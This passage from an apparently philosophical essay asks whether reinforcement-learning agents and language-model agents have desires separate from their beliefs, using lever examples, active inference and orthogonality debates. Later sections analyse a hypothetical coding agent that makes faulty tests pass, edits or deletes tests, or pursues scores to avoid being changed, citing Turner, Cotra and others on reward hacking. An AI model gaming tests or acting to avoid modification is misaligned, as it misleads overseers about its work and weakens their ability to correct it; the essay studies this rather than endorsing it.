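The next situation is *s*′, and the learning rate *η* (eta) sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent's estimate for its present situation is 2. It receives a reward of 1 and moves to a situation with an estimate of 3. If *γ* is 0.9, this suggests a return of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the old estimate was 1.7 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.17. The difference of 1.7 is the same kind of learning signal that Arpaly and Schroeder use to define desire.

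The policy changes too. Two formulas in *Reinforcement Learning* separate choosing an action from learning, and in slightly simplified form they are:

*a* = *π*(*z*; *θ*)

*θ* ← *A*(*θ*, *a*, *z*, *r*)

In these formulas, *z* is the agent's internal summary of its situation, *θ* (theta) is the set of numbers that makes up the policy, and *A* is the training algorithm. The reward *r* appears only in the second formula. It affects the agent's future actions, but the policy does not use it to compute the present action.

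The rule that assigns rewards normally stays fixed, because the engineers chose it. By choosing it, they assume that a single scale can express the agent's goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that a single scale can do this only if the agent's preferences meet five conditions. One is that any two outcomes are comparable. A person may be unable to say how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast, but a reward function has to give each a number.

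### A planner with two levers

Suppose an agent can press either of two levers. The left lever delivers food with probability 0.9, and the right lever delivers water with the same probability. Food is worth 1, water is worth 0.5 and getting nothing is worth 0. After the agent has learned to press the left lever, the value of food drops to 0, roughly as it did for the rats that had eaten their fill, but the probabilities stay the same.

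A planner predicts the outcomes of each action and multiplies each outcome's probability by its value. If the left lever delivers food worth 1 with probability 0.9, and the right lever delivers something worth 0.5 with the same probability, the left lever scores 0.9 and the right 0.45, so the planner presses the left one. If an engineer changes the value of food to 0, the left lever's score falls to 0 and the planner immediately switches to the right lever, even though it still predicts that the left lever will probably deliver food. This is very close to Sinhababu's account of how a desire combines with a means-end belief.

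The planner switched at once because an engineer entered the change into it. Many planners instead have to learn what outcomes are worth. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay about agents of this kind, points out that they can't query the true reward function about outcomes they only imagine, so they have to observe the rewards they actually get.

Suppose the planner reduces its value for food by a tenth each time it receives a worthless portion. The value falls below 0.5, where the right lever becomes the better choice, only after the seventh portion. Since the left lever fails one time in ten, this takes nearly eight presses on average. So planning does not by itself make an agent adapt quickly. Its advantage is that it stores the value of food in a single entry. If ten levers delivered food, those seven portions would lower the value of pressing all ten, even if the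 planner received them without pressing a lever.

The essay describes such a system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them when they don't match the rewards. It also notes that the model of the world and the value function are separate pieces of data. Engineers could locate each in the computer's memory even if nobody could interpret either one. A planner of this kind is about as clear an example of the separate-component claim as there could be.

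### An agent that stores the value of each action

A simpler agent stores the number 0.9 for the left lever and 0.45 for the right, and presses the lever with the higher number. Q-learning, a standard method, produces agents of this kind. The agent doesn't represent that the left lever delivers food. As long as food is worth 1, the agent makes the same choices as the planner.

This agent has no entry for food, so it can't be updated directly when food loses its value. The left lever's stored value falls only when the agent presses that lever and receives a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such press reduces the value by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.81 after one press, 0.478 after six and 0.430 after seven. The value is then below 0.45, so the agent switches. If the engineers had turned learning off before the food lost its value, the agent would never switch.

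The stored 0.9 might have come from food worth 1 that arrives nine times in ten, or from food worth 0.9 that always arrives. An engineer could set the number to 0 to reflect food losing its worth, but she would make the same change if the lever had broken. She can't change what food is worth to the agent without also changing its means-end belief, because a single number combines the two.

She could, however, change the rule for choosing between the numbers. If the agent chose the lower number instead of the higher one, it would press the right lever without any change in its estimates. A Humean might say that the stored values are beliefs about reward and that the rule embodies a desire for reward. The separate-component claim would then be true of this agent, but the desire would be extremely general. An agent that worked for food and one that worked for water would have the same desire,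 so it could not explain the difference between them. Humeans face a similar problem if they explain everything a prudent person does by her desire for her own good.

### A policy trained directly on scores

An agent can also learn without storing any values. Suppose it has a single number, *θ*, that determines its probability *p* of pressing the left lever, by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*θ*). In a basic policy-gradient method, *θ* changes after each press by:

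- *η* × reward × (1 − *p*) if the agent pressed the left lever
- −*η* × reward × *p* if it pressed the right lever

Rewarded actions therefore become more likely. Suppose *p* has reached 0.95 when food loses its value, and that *η* is 1. Pressing the left lever now gives a reward of 0, so *θ* doesn't change, however often the agent presses it. The agent learns only when it presses the right lever and gets water. The reward of 0.5 then lowers *θ* by 0.475, which reduces the probability of pressing left from 95% to about 92%. The agent needs several more of these rewards before it prefers the right lever, and at first it presses that lever only one time in twenty.

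To make training less erratic, engineers often subtract a baseline from the reward. With a baseline of 0.9, close to what the agent used to earn, a left press that earns nothing counts as −0.9 and lowers the probability of pressing left from 95% to 94.8%. In actor-critic methods, a value function called the critic supplies the baseline, while the policy, or actor, chooses the actions. After training, engineers can delete the critic and the policy will behave exactly as before, because the critic's value estimates were used only to train it.

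If food loses its value after training, the agent will still press the left lever 95% of the time. Its formula contains neither a value for food nor a prediction that the lever will deliver it. An engineer can change *θ*, but that directly changes the agent's tendency to press the lever, not anything that explains the tendency.

A policy with one number is too simple to contain a separate part that works like a desire, but a large neural network may be complex enough. Training on scores could produce a network that makes predictions and compares outcomes, although nobody designed it to. According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, whether such a network plans ahead depends on the details of how it is built. The training formula is the same either way, so we can't tell from it whether the network contains a desire-like part.

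### A policy with the desired score as an input

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the policy two inputs: a score to aim for, which he named *desire*(*t*), and the time available. The agent reviews its past actions and the scores that followed them, and learns to repeat those actions when asked for the same scores.

Suppose the agent has practised by pressing the two levers equally often. Every score of 1 followed a left press, every score of 0.5 followed a right press, and scores of 0 followed both equally often. So it will press the left lever when asked for 1, the right lever when asked for 0.5, and either at random when asked for 0. An engineer can change what the agent does by changing the request, without changing anything it has learned.

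In longer tasks, the program keeps the request up to date. The procedure in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) subtracts each reward from the desired total, so an agent that was asked for 5 and has received 2 now aims for 3. After training, engineers can request the maximum, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A request can also specify a relation to a number instead of an exact score. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents to meet such requests in a simple choice problem like the one with the levers and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

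When food loses its value, an agent asked for a score of 1 will keep pressing the left lever, because that used to score 1. It now gets 0 each time, and so learns that the left lever leads to 0 without learning that it is a bad way to get 1. It may carry on until the old examples drop out of its memory. If an engineer asks for 0.5 instead, it will switch to the right lever immediately. She can change the score it aims for, but she can't change the value of food separately, because the learned connection between a score of 1 and the left lever combines what the lever delivers with what food was worth.

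Another difficulty arises when rewards depend on chance. Imagine a third lever that gives a reward of 2 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.02. An agent asked for 2 would always press it, since no other lever has ever given 2. Schmidhuber proposes training the agent on requests for average rewards instead, so that it learns to press the left lever when asked for 0.9 and the third lever when asked for 0.02. The agent must then estimate the average reward of each action, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that this brings back central parts of traditional reinforcement learning.

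The desired score is sometimes harder to find. In one of Schmidhuber's variants, the agent receives the request only at the start, and a neural network stores it. To change the agent's aim halfway through, an engineer would have to give it a new request or find where the network had stored the old one. Schmidhuber also suggests that once an agent is successful, engineers should train a smaller network to copy its behaviour without the request. A network that copied the presses made when the request was for 1 would press the left lever just as reliably, but it could not be given a different request. It would behave the same way without the component that satisfied the separate-component claim.

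### Preferences written as probabilities

In active inference, an agent has a model that predicts what it will observe, and it uses this model both to perceive and to act. Engineers express what the agent should aim for as a probability distribution over observations, with preferred observations having higher probabilities. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give a formula for turning the utility *U* of each observation into such a probability:

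*P*(*o*) = *e*^*U*(*o*) / (sum of *e*^*U* for all possible observations)

The agent then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about what it would observe even if it knew the state of the world. Risk is how much the observations it predicts differ from those it prefers, calculated as the sum of *Q*(*o*) × log[*Q*(*o*)/*P*(*o*)] over all observations, where *Q*(*o*) is the predicted probability of an observation.

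Suppose the agent can always see exactly what a lever has delivered, so that ambiguity is 0. Using the same values for food, water and nothing as before, the preferences and risks are:

| | Food worth 1 | Food worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred probability of food | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Preferred probability of water | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Preferred probability of nothing | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Risk of pressing left | 0.46 | 0.97 |
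| Risk of pressing right | 0.91 | 0.52 |

At first, the left lever has the lower risk. After an engineer changes the preferences, the right lever does, so the agent switches immediately. The levers differ by 0.45 before and after the change, as they did for the planner.

As with the planner, someone has to make this change. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that engineers generally have to specify the preferences in advance, because most active inference agents can't learn what they should do.

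### The dispute over active inference

Many supporters of active inference say that an agent has no desires, only predictions that it acts to make come true. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes how an "optimism bias" in the agent's model makes preferred sensations count as more likely. Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston say in their 2022 textbook that the idea of prior belief replaces the idea of value. If this is right, active inference agents are counterexamples to the Humean theory.

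According to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum's *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in the formula for expected free energy do what we ordinarily take desires to do and have the same direction of fit. On this view, the decision models in active inference contain desires under another name.

Junker and colleagues think that people on both sides have conflated two theories. In the optimistic version, the agent predicts that it will have a full stomach. When its stomach is empty, the prediction is wrong, and eating corrects the error. This is meant to explain why the agent doesn't sit in a dark room, where it could predict everything perfectly. But the agent has to keep the prediction despite evidence against it. If it revised the prediction instead, it would conclude that it was going to be hungry and stay where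 it was.

The philosopher Colin Klein argues that such an agent could not learn when to stop wanting something. Someone who drinks tap water when thirsty should stop if she learns that it is contaminated. If her drinking depends on a prediction that she will drink, she must keep that prediction through a long spell without water but drop it when she learns of the contamination. There would be far too many such exceptions to build in. Likewise, in the lever case, an agent that stubbornly predicts food will keep pressing the left lever when food is worthless, unless something other than evidence about what it will receive can change the prediction. A Humean will say that the prediction changes because what the agent wants has changed.

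In what Junker and colleagues call the preference version, the agent keeps its beliefs and preferences in separate tables. Table A records how observations depend on the state of the world, table B records how actions change that state, and table C records the preferred observations. Their example is an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on describing agency in AI systems, likewise separates what the agent has inferred about hidden states from its preferences about observations.

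The agent changes tables A and B to match the world, but it changes the world to match table C, so table C has a different direction of fit. Parr and his co-authors could reply that table C also contains beliefs, but in this literature "belief" means any probability distribution, regardless of its direction of fit.

A better objection is that some agents learn table C in the same way as the others. In later work that Junker and colleagues discuss, Sajid and co-authors describe agents that come to prefer whatever they observe most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with a single restaurant. It orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and begins to favour it, so it orders spaghetti even more often until it eats nothing else. In some simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

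Such an agent's preferences respond to the same evidence as its expectations, so it is unlikely to keep wanting red in a blue world. Junker and colleagues conclude that a separate table is not enough, and that a Humean agent also needs a separate way of updating its preferences. This seems right about what makes desires useful, but the separate-component claim doesn't require separate updating. An engineer could still change only table C, and the agent would immediately act differently. Even if learning later brought its preferences back into line with its expectations, the two would still be separate components that influence each other over time.

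### Notation and mechanism

Sajid and colleagues say that the contrast between rewards and preferences is "in one sense" a "false distinction", because we can treat the logarithm of a preferred probability as a reward. *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019) uses active inference to derive a training method that closely resembles ordinary policy gradients, and similarly notes that we can define rewards as states that the agent strongly expects.

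But active inference and planning sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose we give the agent in the table two new levers while food is still worth 1. One always delivers food. The other delivers food 51% of the time, water 31% and nothing 19%, to the nearest per cent. A planner seeks the highest average worth, so it would choose the certain food, which is worth 1, over the mixture, which is worth 0.66 on average. The active inference agent tries to get outcomes in the preferred proportions, so it would choose the mixture, which matches them exactly and therefore has a risk of 0, compared with 0.68 for the certain food.

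This difference disappears if the agent's preferences are concentrated entirely on the best outcomes. Even then, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that the standard method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A more elaborate version, in which the agent also considers how it would choose at later steps, can maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

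The separate-component claim depends on what an engineer can change independently. With the original two levers, lowering the value of food in the planner had the same effect as lowering its preferred probability in the active inference agent, and neither change altered the predictions about the levers. In this respect the two agents differ only in notation, and calling the preference a belief does not make the active inference agent any less Humean. An agent that combines the probability of food and its value in a single stored number differs in mechanism, because an engineer cannot change one without changing the other.

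The same test also works against a more radical argument. According to the free energy principle, anything that keeps itself in existence will at least appear to minimise free energy. Some supporters of active inference conclude from this that goals and desires do not really exist. But as Junker and colleagues point out, if the principle only means that we can describe such things *as if* they minimised free energy, it leaves open how they do it. The same description might fit a person and a drop of oil, and we would still have to find out whether the person had a separate component that the oil lacked.

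### Which designs have a separate component

The separate-component claim is true of the planner and of the preference version of active inference. It is also true of the policy with a desired score as an input, although the component that can vary is an aim for a score, not for food. It is true of an agent with stored action values only if the agent's rule for picking the highest number counts as a desire. It is not true of the optimistic version of active inference, because the same prediction is supposed to represent what will happen and to move the agent. The formula for a policy trained directly on scores has no separate component either, though a large network might develop one. So the claim is not true of every system that learns to get food, and a Humean who thinks it is true of every possible agent has to say that some of these systems do not act for an end.

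We could not have learned this by watching the agents in training, since all of them could have learned to press the left lever nearly every time. Sajid and colleagues compared an active inference agent, a Q-learning agent and an agent that planned with a learned model. The agents had to cross a small grid representing a frozen lake, and all three did well while the grid stayed the same.

Changing the value of food is more informative, but it can mislead too. Suppose engineers train a policy directly on scores, in sessions where a light comes on whenever food is worthless. The policy will learn to press the right lever when the light is on and the left lever when it is off. It will then switch levers as quickly as the planner, without representing the value of food. To tell the two apart, we would have to make food worthless in a way the training never covered, or look inside the agent and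 try to change its preference directly.

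## Whether an agent trained on scores has desires

The formula for training a policy on scores does not settle whether the trained network contains anything like a desire. The question also arises for AI systems that people already use, such as a language model that engineers have trained on pass-or-fail scores and given tools to read files, edit them and run programs.

Suppose this coding agent has to repair a program that works out delivery charges for an online grocery shop. It changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. When it stops, a set of tests checks the charges. The agent scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

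To make such an agent, engineers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then have it attempt many problems and adjust it according to its scores. In one common method, the network attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each score with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. The program then makes everything the network wrote in the passing attempts a little more likely and everything in the failing ones a little less likely. After training, engineers usually freeze the network, and it works for customers without receiving any scores.

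### Whether it is an agent

In an abstract on the academic website PhilPeople, the philosopher Patrick Butlin notes that systems like this are not obviously agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. A model that has learned to predict text might produce "I'll fix the bug" only because programmers often write that.

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) proposes a test that starts from a theory of the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a bird's peck at a red pellet counts as an action because the bird has learned to connect a certain visual state with pecking, and learned this partly because that state goes with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, meets the same conditions without pursuing anything. It has learned to output "panda" when it is in a state that goes with pictures of pandas.

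According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it could not learn to give a label for the sake of what would follow. An agent has to learn to do things because they contribute to a good result over a series of exchanges with its environment.

A model trained only to predict text also fails this test, because its predictions during training don't affect what text it receives next. The coding agent passes because training on the final score teaches it to run the program before editing it. Running the program earns no score, but the resulting error message makes a successful repair more likely.

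The model's use of tools makes the verdict clearer. If it only wrote one answer and received one score, its task would resemble choosing between slot machines. Butlin does not count systems that only solve such problems as agents, because their choices don't change their situation. One could reply that each word the model writes changes the text from which it produces the next. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, reports that Butlin later accepted this for chatbots, while noting that their training usually covers single replies rather than whole conversations.

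Butlin's test for agency concerns a system's history. He thinks that a system remains an agent after engineers freeze it, but that a second network trained to copy its behaviour would not be an agent, even if customers couldn't tell the two apart. This is hard to accept if agency depends on how a system works now. Butlin replies that an account based only on present causes would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from a program that has learned to play video games, since neither does much reasoning when it responds.

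But being an agent in this sense is different from having a separate desire. A planner whose engineers supplied both its predictions and its values would have a component that works like a desire, but it would fail Butlin's test because it had learned nothing. A Q-learning agent can pass the test even though its stored numbers don't separate an action's results from the value of those results.

### Acting for reasons

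Butlin also thinks that some artificial agents act more like the shopper. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) argues that systems that plan by searching ahead with a model of their environment are capable of what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that Butlin thinks these systems act on facts that favour their actions, given their goals.

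A Humean can readily accept this view because of the words "given their goals". The fact that a lever delivers food favours pressing it only for a system that has food as a goal. The coding agent may search ahead too, since it can write "if I change this line, weekend deliveries will cost double" and then leave the line unchanged. Whether that sentence stopped it is an empirical question, because a model can produce plausible reasoning that has little influence on what it does.

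Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, in which a system keeps separate estimates of what its actions lead to and what those outcomes are worth. A person's brain may do similar calculations to guide her hand without her knowing, and we wouldn't call the results her reasons. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require an agent to recognise its reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them. He treats acting for reasons as one of five respects in which a system can be more or less of an agent. The verdicts below on the coding agent are a rough application of his account.

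| Respect | What counts towards it | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeping to an aim despite obstacles, and at a higher level goal-directed control | Keeps trying after errors, but may not have separate estimates |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world | Waits for a request, but has learned most of what it uses |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | Edits files itself, but can do little outside a computer |
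| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value, over longer periods | Plans at least for the length of a task |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Writes about its reasons, which may not be reflection |

Dung's account is more informative than a yes or no, but its definition of belief favours the Humean from the start. It requires beliefs to be "sufficiently decoupled from motivational states", so a single state that both represented hunger as bad and moved someone to avoid it would not be a belief. McDowell would have no reason to accept this definition. Dung's account is therefore not evidence that agents who act for reasons have desires separate from their beliefs.

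### A desire in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a biography in plain English and a growing file of memories. A program passes the relevant parts of both to a language model, which rates how important the memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident went round the town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do at the party.

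On the dispositional theory, the resident wanted a party because it was disposed to do what would bring one about if its beliefs were true. On the interpretationist theory of Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have a desire is to behave in ways that the desire makes sense of, and little would connect the resident's conversations if it had not wanted the party. On the representational theory, associated with the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, a desire is an inner representation with the right content and the right effects. Many philosophers have thought that people think in some kind of inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the residents of Smallville think in English.

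The separate-component claim looks obviously true here. An engineer could delete the sentence about the party and leave every memory in place. The resident would still know its neighbours but would stop inviting them.

However, "You want to plan a party" is also a piece of information. A woman may believe her therapist's remark that she wants to reconcile with her father, and still do nothing. The sentence affects what the resident does in Smallville because the language model tends to continue a text in a way that suits the character described. If that tendency is the real desire, all the residents share it, so it can't explain why only one of them planned a party. If it isn't a desire, an opponent of Hume could say that a mere description moved the resident. A Humean would do better to say that the sentence counts as the resident's desire because of what it does in the whole system, whatever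 its grammatical form. The request to repair the delivery charges may play the same part for the coding agent.

Butlin accepts that the residents are agents but doubts that they have desires. As *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains, he appeals to Quinn's man with the radios, who has a state that combines with his beliefs to produce action but seems to have no reason to turn the radios on. Butlin proposes two further conditions. A desire must feed into practical reasoning, whose function is to find actions that serve the agent's aims, and the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, people drop desires that keep leading to frustration.

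The residents fail the second condition, because designers wrote their goals and nothing in the town revises them. The coding agent comes somewhat closer to meeting it. A single kind of score shaped all its tendencies, so training would have weakened any that regularly interfered with the rest, but only until the engineers froze the agent. It is also unclear whether Butlin has found what every desire needs or only what human desires are usually like, since a man who wakes up after a brain injury with a sudden, isolated craving for chalk surely wants chalk.

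### What each theory says about the coding agent

The dispositional theory gives the quickest answer, which is that the agent does have desires. If the file is locked, the agent looks for another way to change the charges, and if one repair fails, it tries another. Some writers on AI safety use "want" in this sense. If Anyone Builds It's *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings. The presence claim is then true of the coding agent, but it explains what moves the agent no better than Foot's "motivational direction" explained what moved the shopper.

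Sinhababu's theory is more demanding. He expects a desire to direct attention, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the residents of Smallville consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve attention. But Sinhababu also expects a desire to produce pleasure at good news, and on theories that tie desire to conscious pleasure, a system without consciousness has no desires.

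For an interpretationist, whether the agent has desires depends a lot on how consistent it is. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language model agents inherit the faults of the models inside them, which make things up, behave unpredictably, and can be talked out of their instructions. If the coding agent carefully repairs the charges on Monday and deletes the tests on Tuesday because someone phrased the request differently, no single aim makes sense of both days. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, notes that approaches based on patterns of behaviour need this kind of coherence, whereas approaches that look for real inner representations do not. Someone who takes the second approach can say that the agent had a goal on both days but that the goal influenced its behaviour unreliably. Inconsistency doesn't always prevent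 interpretation, though, since we interpret people, who are inconsistent too.

According to the reward theory of desire, to want something is to be organised so that that thing triggers a learning signal. The coding agent might therefore count as wanting the tests to pass during training, although the signal came from a training program outside the network. Once engineers disconnect that program, nothing triggers learning, so the agent would lose all its desires while behaving exactly as before. One can accept this conclusion or take it as a sign that the theory describes how animals want things rather than what wanting is.

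### The score, the task and its own good

If the agent has a desire, it could be a desire to do the task, to get a high score or to promote its own good, among other things. Suppose one of the tests is faulty and passes only if delivery is free on orders that should have a £3 delivery charge. An agent moved by the task will charge £3, report the faulty test and score 0. An agent moved by the score will make delivery free, or change the test if it can, and score 1. An agent moved by its own good will do whatever it judges best for itself, which we can't predict until we know what, if anything, is good for it.

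The thought "this will raise my score" is only a means-end belief, though it is easily confused with a prudential judgement like the shopper's thought that a trip to the supermarket will save her from hunger. A student who thinks "this answer will get me a higher mark" makes a prudential judgement only if she also thinks a higher mark would be good for her, and she might not think so if she is taking the exam as a favour to a researcher. Likewise, the coding agent's thought is a prudential judgement only if the agent takes a higher score to be good for it. If a higher score isn't good for the agent, that judgement is false.

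On the simple desire theory of welfare, a high score is good for the agent if the agent wants one. But then the agent must already have a desire, so the case doesn't give an opponent of Hume an example of a judgement that moves an agent without a desire.

Many desire theorists also deny that every desire bears on welfare. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, distinguishes behavioural desires, which are states that motivate, from attitudinal desires, which involve finding a prospect attractive. Someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what she wants in the behavioural sense, but she gives up something she finds attractive for the sake of manners. Mogensen thinks only attitudinal desires bear on welfare, and that they require positive emotion or something like it, though perhaps not consciousness. On several leading theories, emotion involves sensing the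 state of one's own body, which a language model cannot do. He adds that these theories may be too closely modelled on animals.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a condition that is easier to meet. Under this condition, an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrives at the action by reasoning from its basic goals, and not through compulsion or habit. A coding agent that works out how to get a high score might meet this condition, but one that edits tests out of habit would not. However, *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that if genuine desires must be connected to conscious experience, non-conscious systems may have no welfare.

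A high score might instead be good for the agent because it feels good. Butlin's slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* explain why this is doubtful in the ordinary case. The training program uses the score only after the network has responded. Butlin quotes Andy Han as saying, "Models don't see reward". In algorithm distillation, however, the network's input includes its earlier rewards, so it can connect them with what it did and act differently. The coding agent may also run some tests itself and read that three have failed. That message is not its score, but it can be evidence of what the score will be.

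It is also unclear what "my" or "me" would refer to in a language model's judgements about its score. One paper listed on PhilPeople is about which of the things associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. The candidates include a single running conversation and a character that appears in many conversations. If the mind is the conversation, it is over by the time the training program uses the score. The program then changes the network that later conversations will run on, so the judgement that a high score would be good for *me* would be like a judgement about one's descendants.

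### Turner's argument

The agent might pursue a high score even if getting one would not be good for it. Engineers often describe reinforcement learning as if the agent were bound to do so. Abel and colleagues list, as one of the field's dogmas, the "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued against this way of thinking in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He pointed out that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, rather than motivating the agent in advance as a promised prize would. If the coding agent passes because it checked how the program rounds prices, training makes it more likely to check rounding next time. This can happen without the agent representing the score, let alone wanting it.

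Training is also imprecise in what it strengthens. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes reward as a little demon that edits desires without understanding them. When the reward is a surprise, the demon might adjust the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about. If the coding agent was thinking about tidy code when it passed, it might come to favour tidy code. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music, praise, or the smell of the piano room.

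According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin's earlier paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) distinguishes desires from basic drives such as the drive for food, partly because of experiments on incentive learning, like those with Balleine's hungry rats. On this view, hunger helps an animal learn what to want but is not itself a want. Turner gives the score a similar role.

The argument shows that training an agent on a score doesn't guarantee that the agent will want it. Trained agents might still want it, and Turner did not claim that they never could.

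### Why training might still favour the score

The usual reply is that training favours whatever scores well, and wanting a high score is a very effective way to get one. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra argued that a capable enough model would learn to do what gets high ratings even when its developers want something else, because honest attempts at the task would sometimes be rated lower.

Suppose that 5% of the problems have faulty tests that reject every correct program. On the other 95%, an agent moved by the task and an agent moved by the score each pass 80% of the time. The first agent's average score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The second also passes all the faulty tests by writing incorrect programs that they accept, so its average is 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81. Training will therefore push a network towards the second agent's behaviour. If the engineers repair the tests, both agents score 0.80 and training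 no longer favours the second.

Turner's point still matters, because training can strengthen only what the agent does. An agent that never tries to satisfy a faulty test will never receive the reward for it. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about people who cheat in tests, so it is likely to try sooner or later.

A bigger difficulty for the reply is that the agent gets the extra 0.05 for its behaviour, whatever its motive. An agent that wanted the screen to show "all tests passed" would earn it too, and so would one with a habit of changing whatever a failing test flags. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat training as selecting motivations through the behaviour they cause, and conclude that several very different motivations could do about equally well. The agent might want the score or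 something closely tied to it. It might want some distant outcome and seek a high score as a means, for instance because a model that scores badly will be changed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high scores.

An agent that seeks a high score as a means is an ordinary Humean case. It desires a distant outcome and believes that a high score will help bring it about, so its desire for the score is a motivated one. Unlike an agent that wanted the score for its own sake, it would stop seeking high scores if it learned that they no longer affected what happened to it.

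Selection also has to work on what the model has already learned, and before scoring starts it has learned from text to imitate many kinds of people. *The persona selection model* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that later training largely picks out and refines one of these characters. Butlin makes a related suggestion about representations in language models that seem to evaluate things as good or bad. These representations affect which tasks a model chooses, but appear to come more from modelling a persona than from reinforcement learning. If so, a coding agent may want the delivery charges to be right because a conscientious programmer would, and the scores may only have strengthened a motive it had learned from text.

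On all of these accounts, the agent has its motives before any customer asks it for anything. This seems to support the priority claim, but only because the accounts are about the motives that training produces. They are all compatible with an agent later reading something, concluding that a new end is worth pursuing, and pursuing it.

### Whether intelligence and goals can vary independently

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the Humean theory part of a well-known argument about AI. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

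On the Humean theory, beliefs alone never move anyone, so a very intelligent machine could believe that counting sand is pointless and go on counting. This answers the objection that such a machine would realise its goal was pointless and be moved by that realisation to do something else.

Bostrom cites Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu as recent defenders of the theory. But Sinhababu's version covers only human beings. Bostrom's claim is about all possible agents, so he would need a version that applies to all of them.

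However, he does not think his thesis depends on the theory, and he gives three ways the thesis could be true without it. The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the beliefs that would move it. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers towards a goal.

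The first of these is enough to answer most internalists, who claim only that judging something good brings *some* motivation. The second depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

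Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticised this use of "intelligence" in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the usual case that AI could threaten humanity's existence relies on two meanings of the word. The claim that machines will surpass us and escape our control requires them to have general intelligence like ours, including the ability to reflect on their goals. The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is plausible only if intelligence is just skill at finding means to a goal. They think that if the argument uses one meaning throughout, at least one of its premises is false.

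Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that this sort of criticism misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Knowing that an agent can think about its goals does not tell us what it will conclude or what it will then do. The sand-counter might consider as thoroughly as any philosopher whether counting sand is worthwhile, and still carry on counting. To rule this out, a critic has to show both that good enough reasoning would lead the sand-counter to judge its goal worthless and that this judgement would move it more strongly than the goal does.

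Dung also denies that moral internalism would make a superintelligence good. If nobody can judge an action wrong without some motivation to avoid it, a machine with no such motivation has not made the judgement. It might still predict which actions people will call wrong, and use those predictions to get its sand counted. Likewise, a machine could know everything about what people mean by "good for me", and which events would count as good for it on each theory of welfare, without making the prudential judgement that internalists say would move it.

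## Experiments that change what a trained system believes or wants

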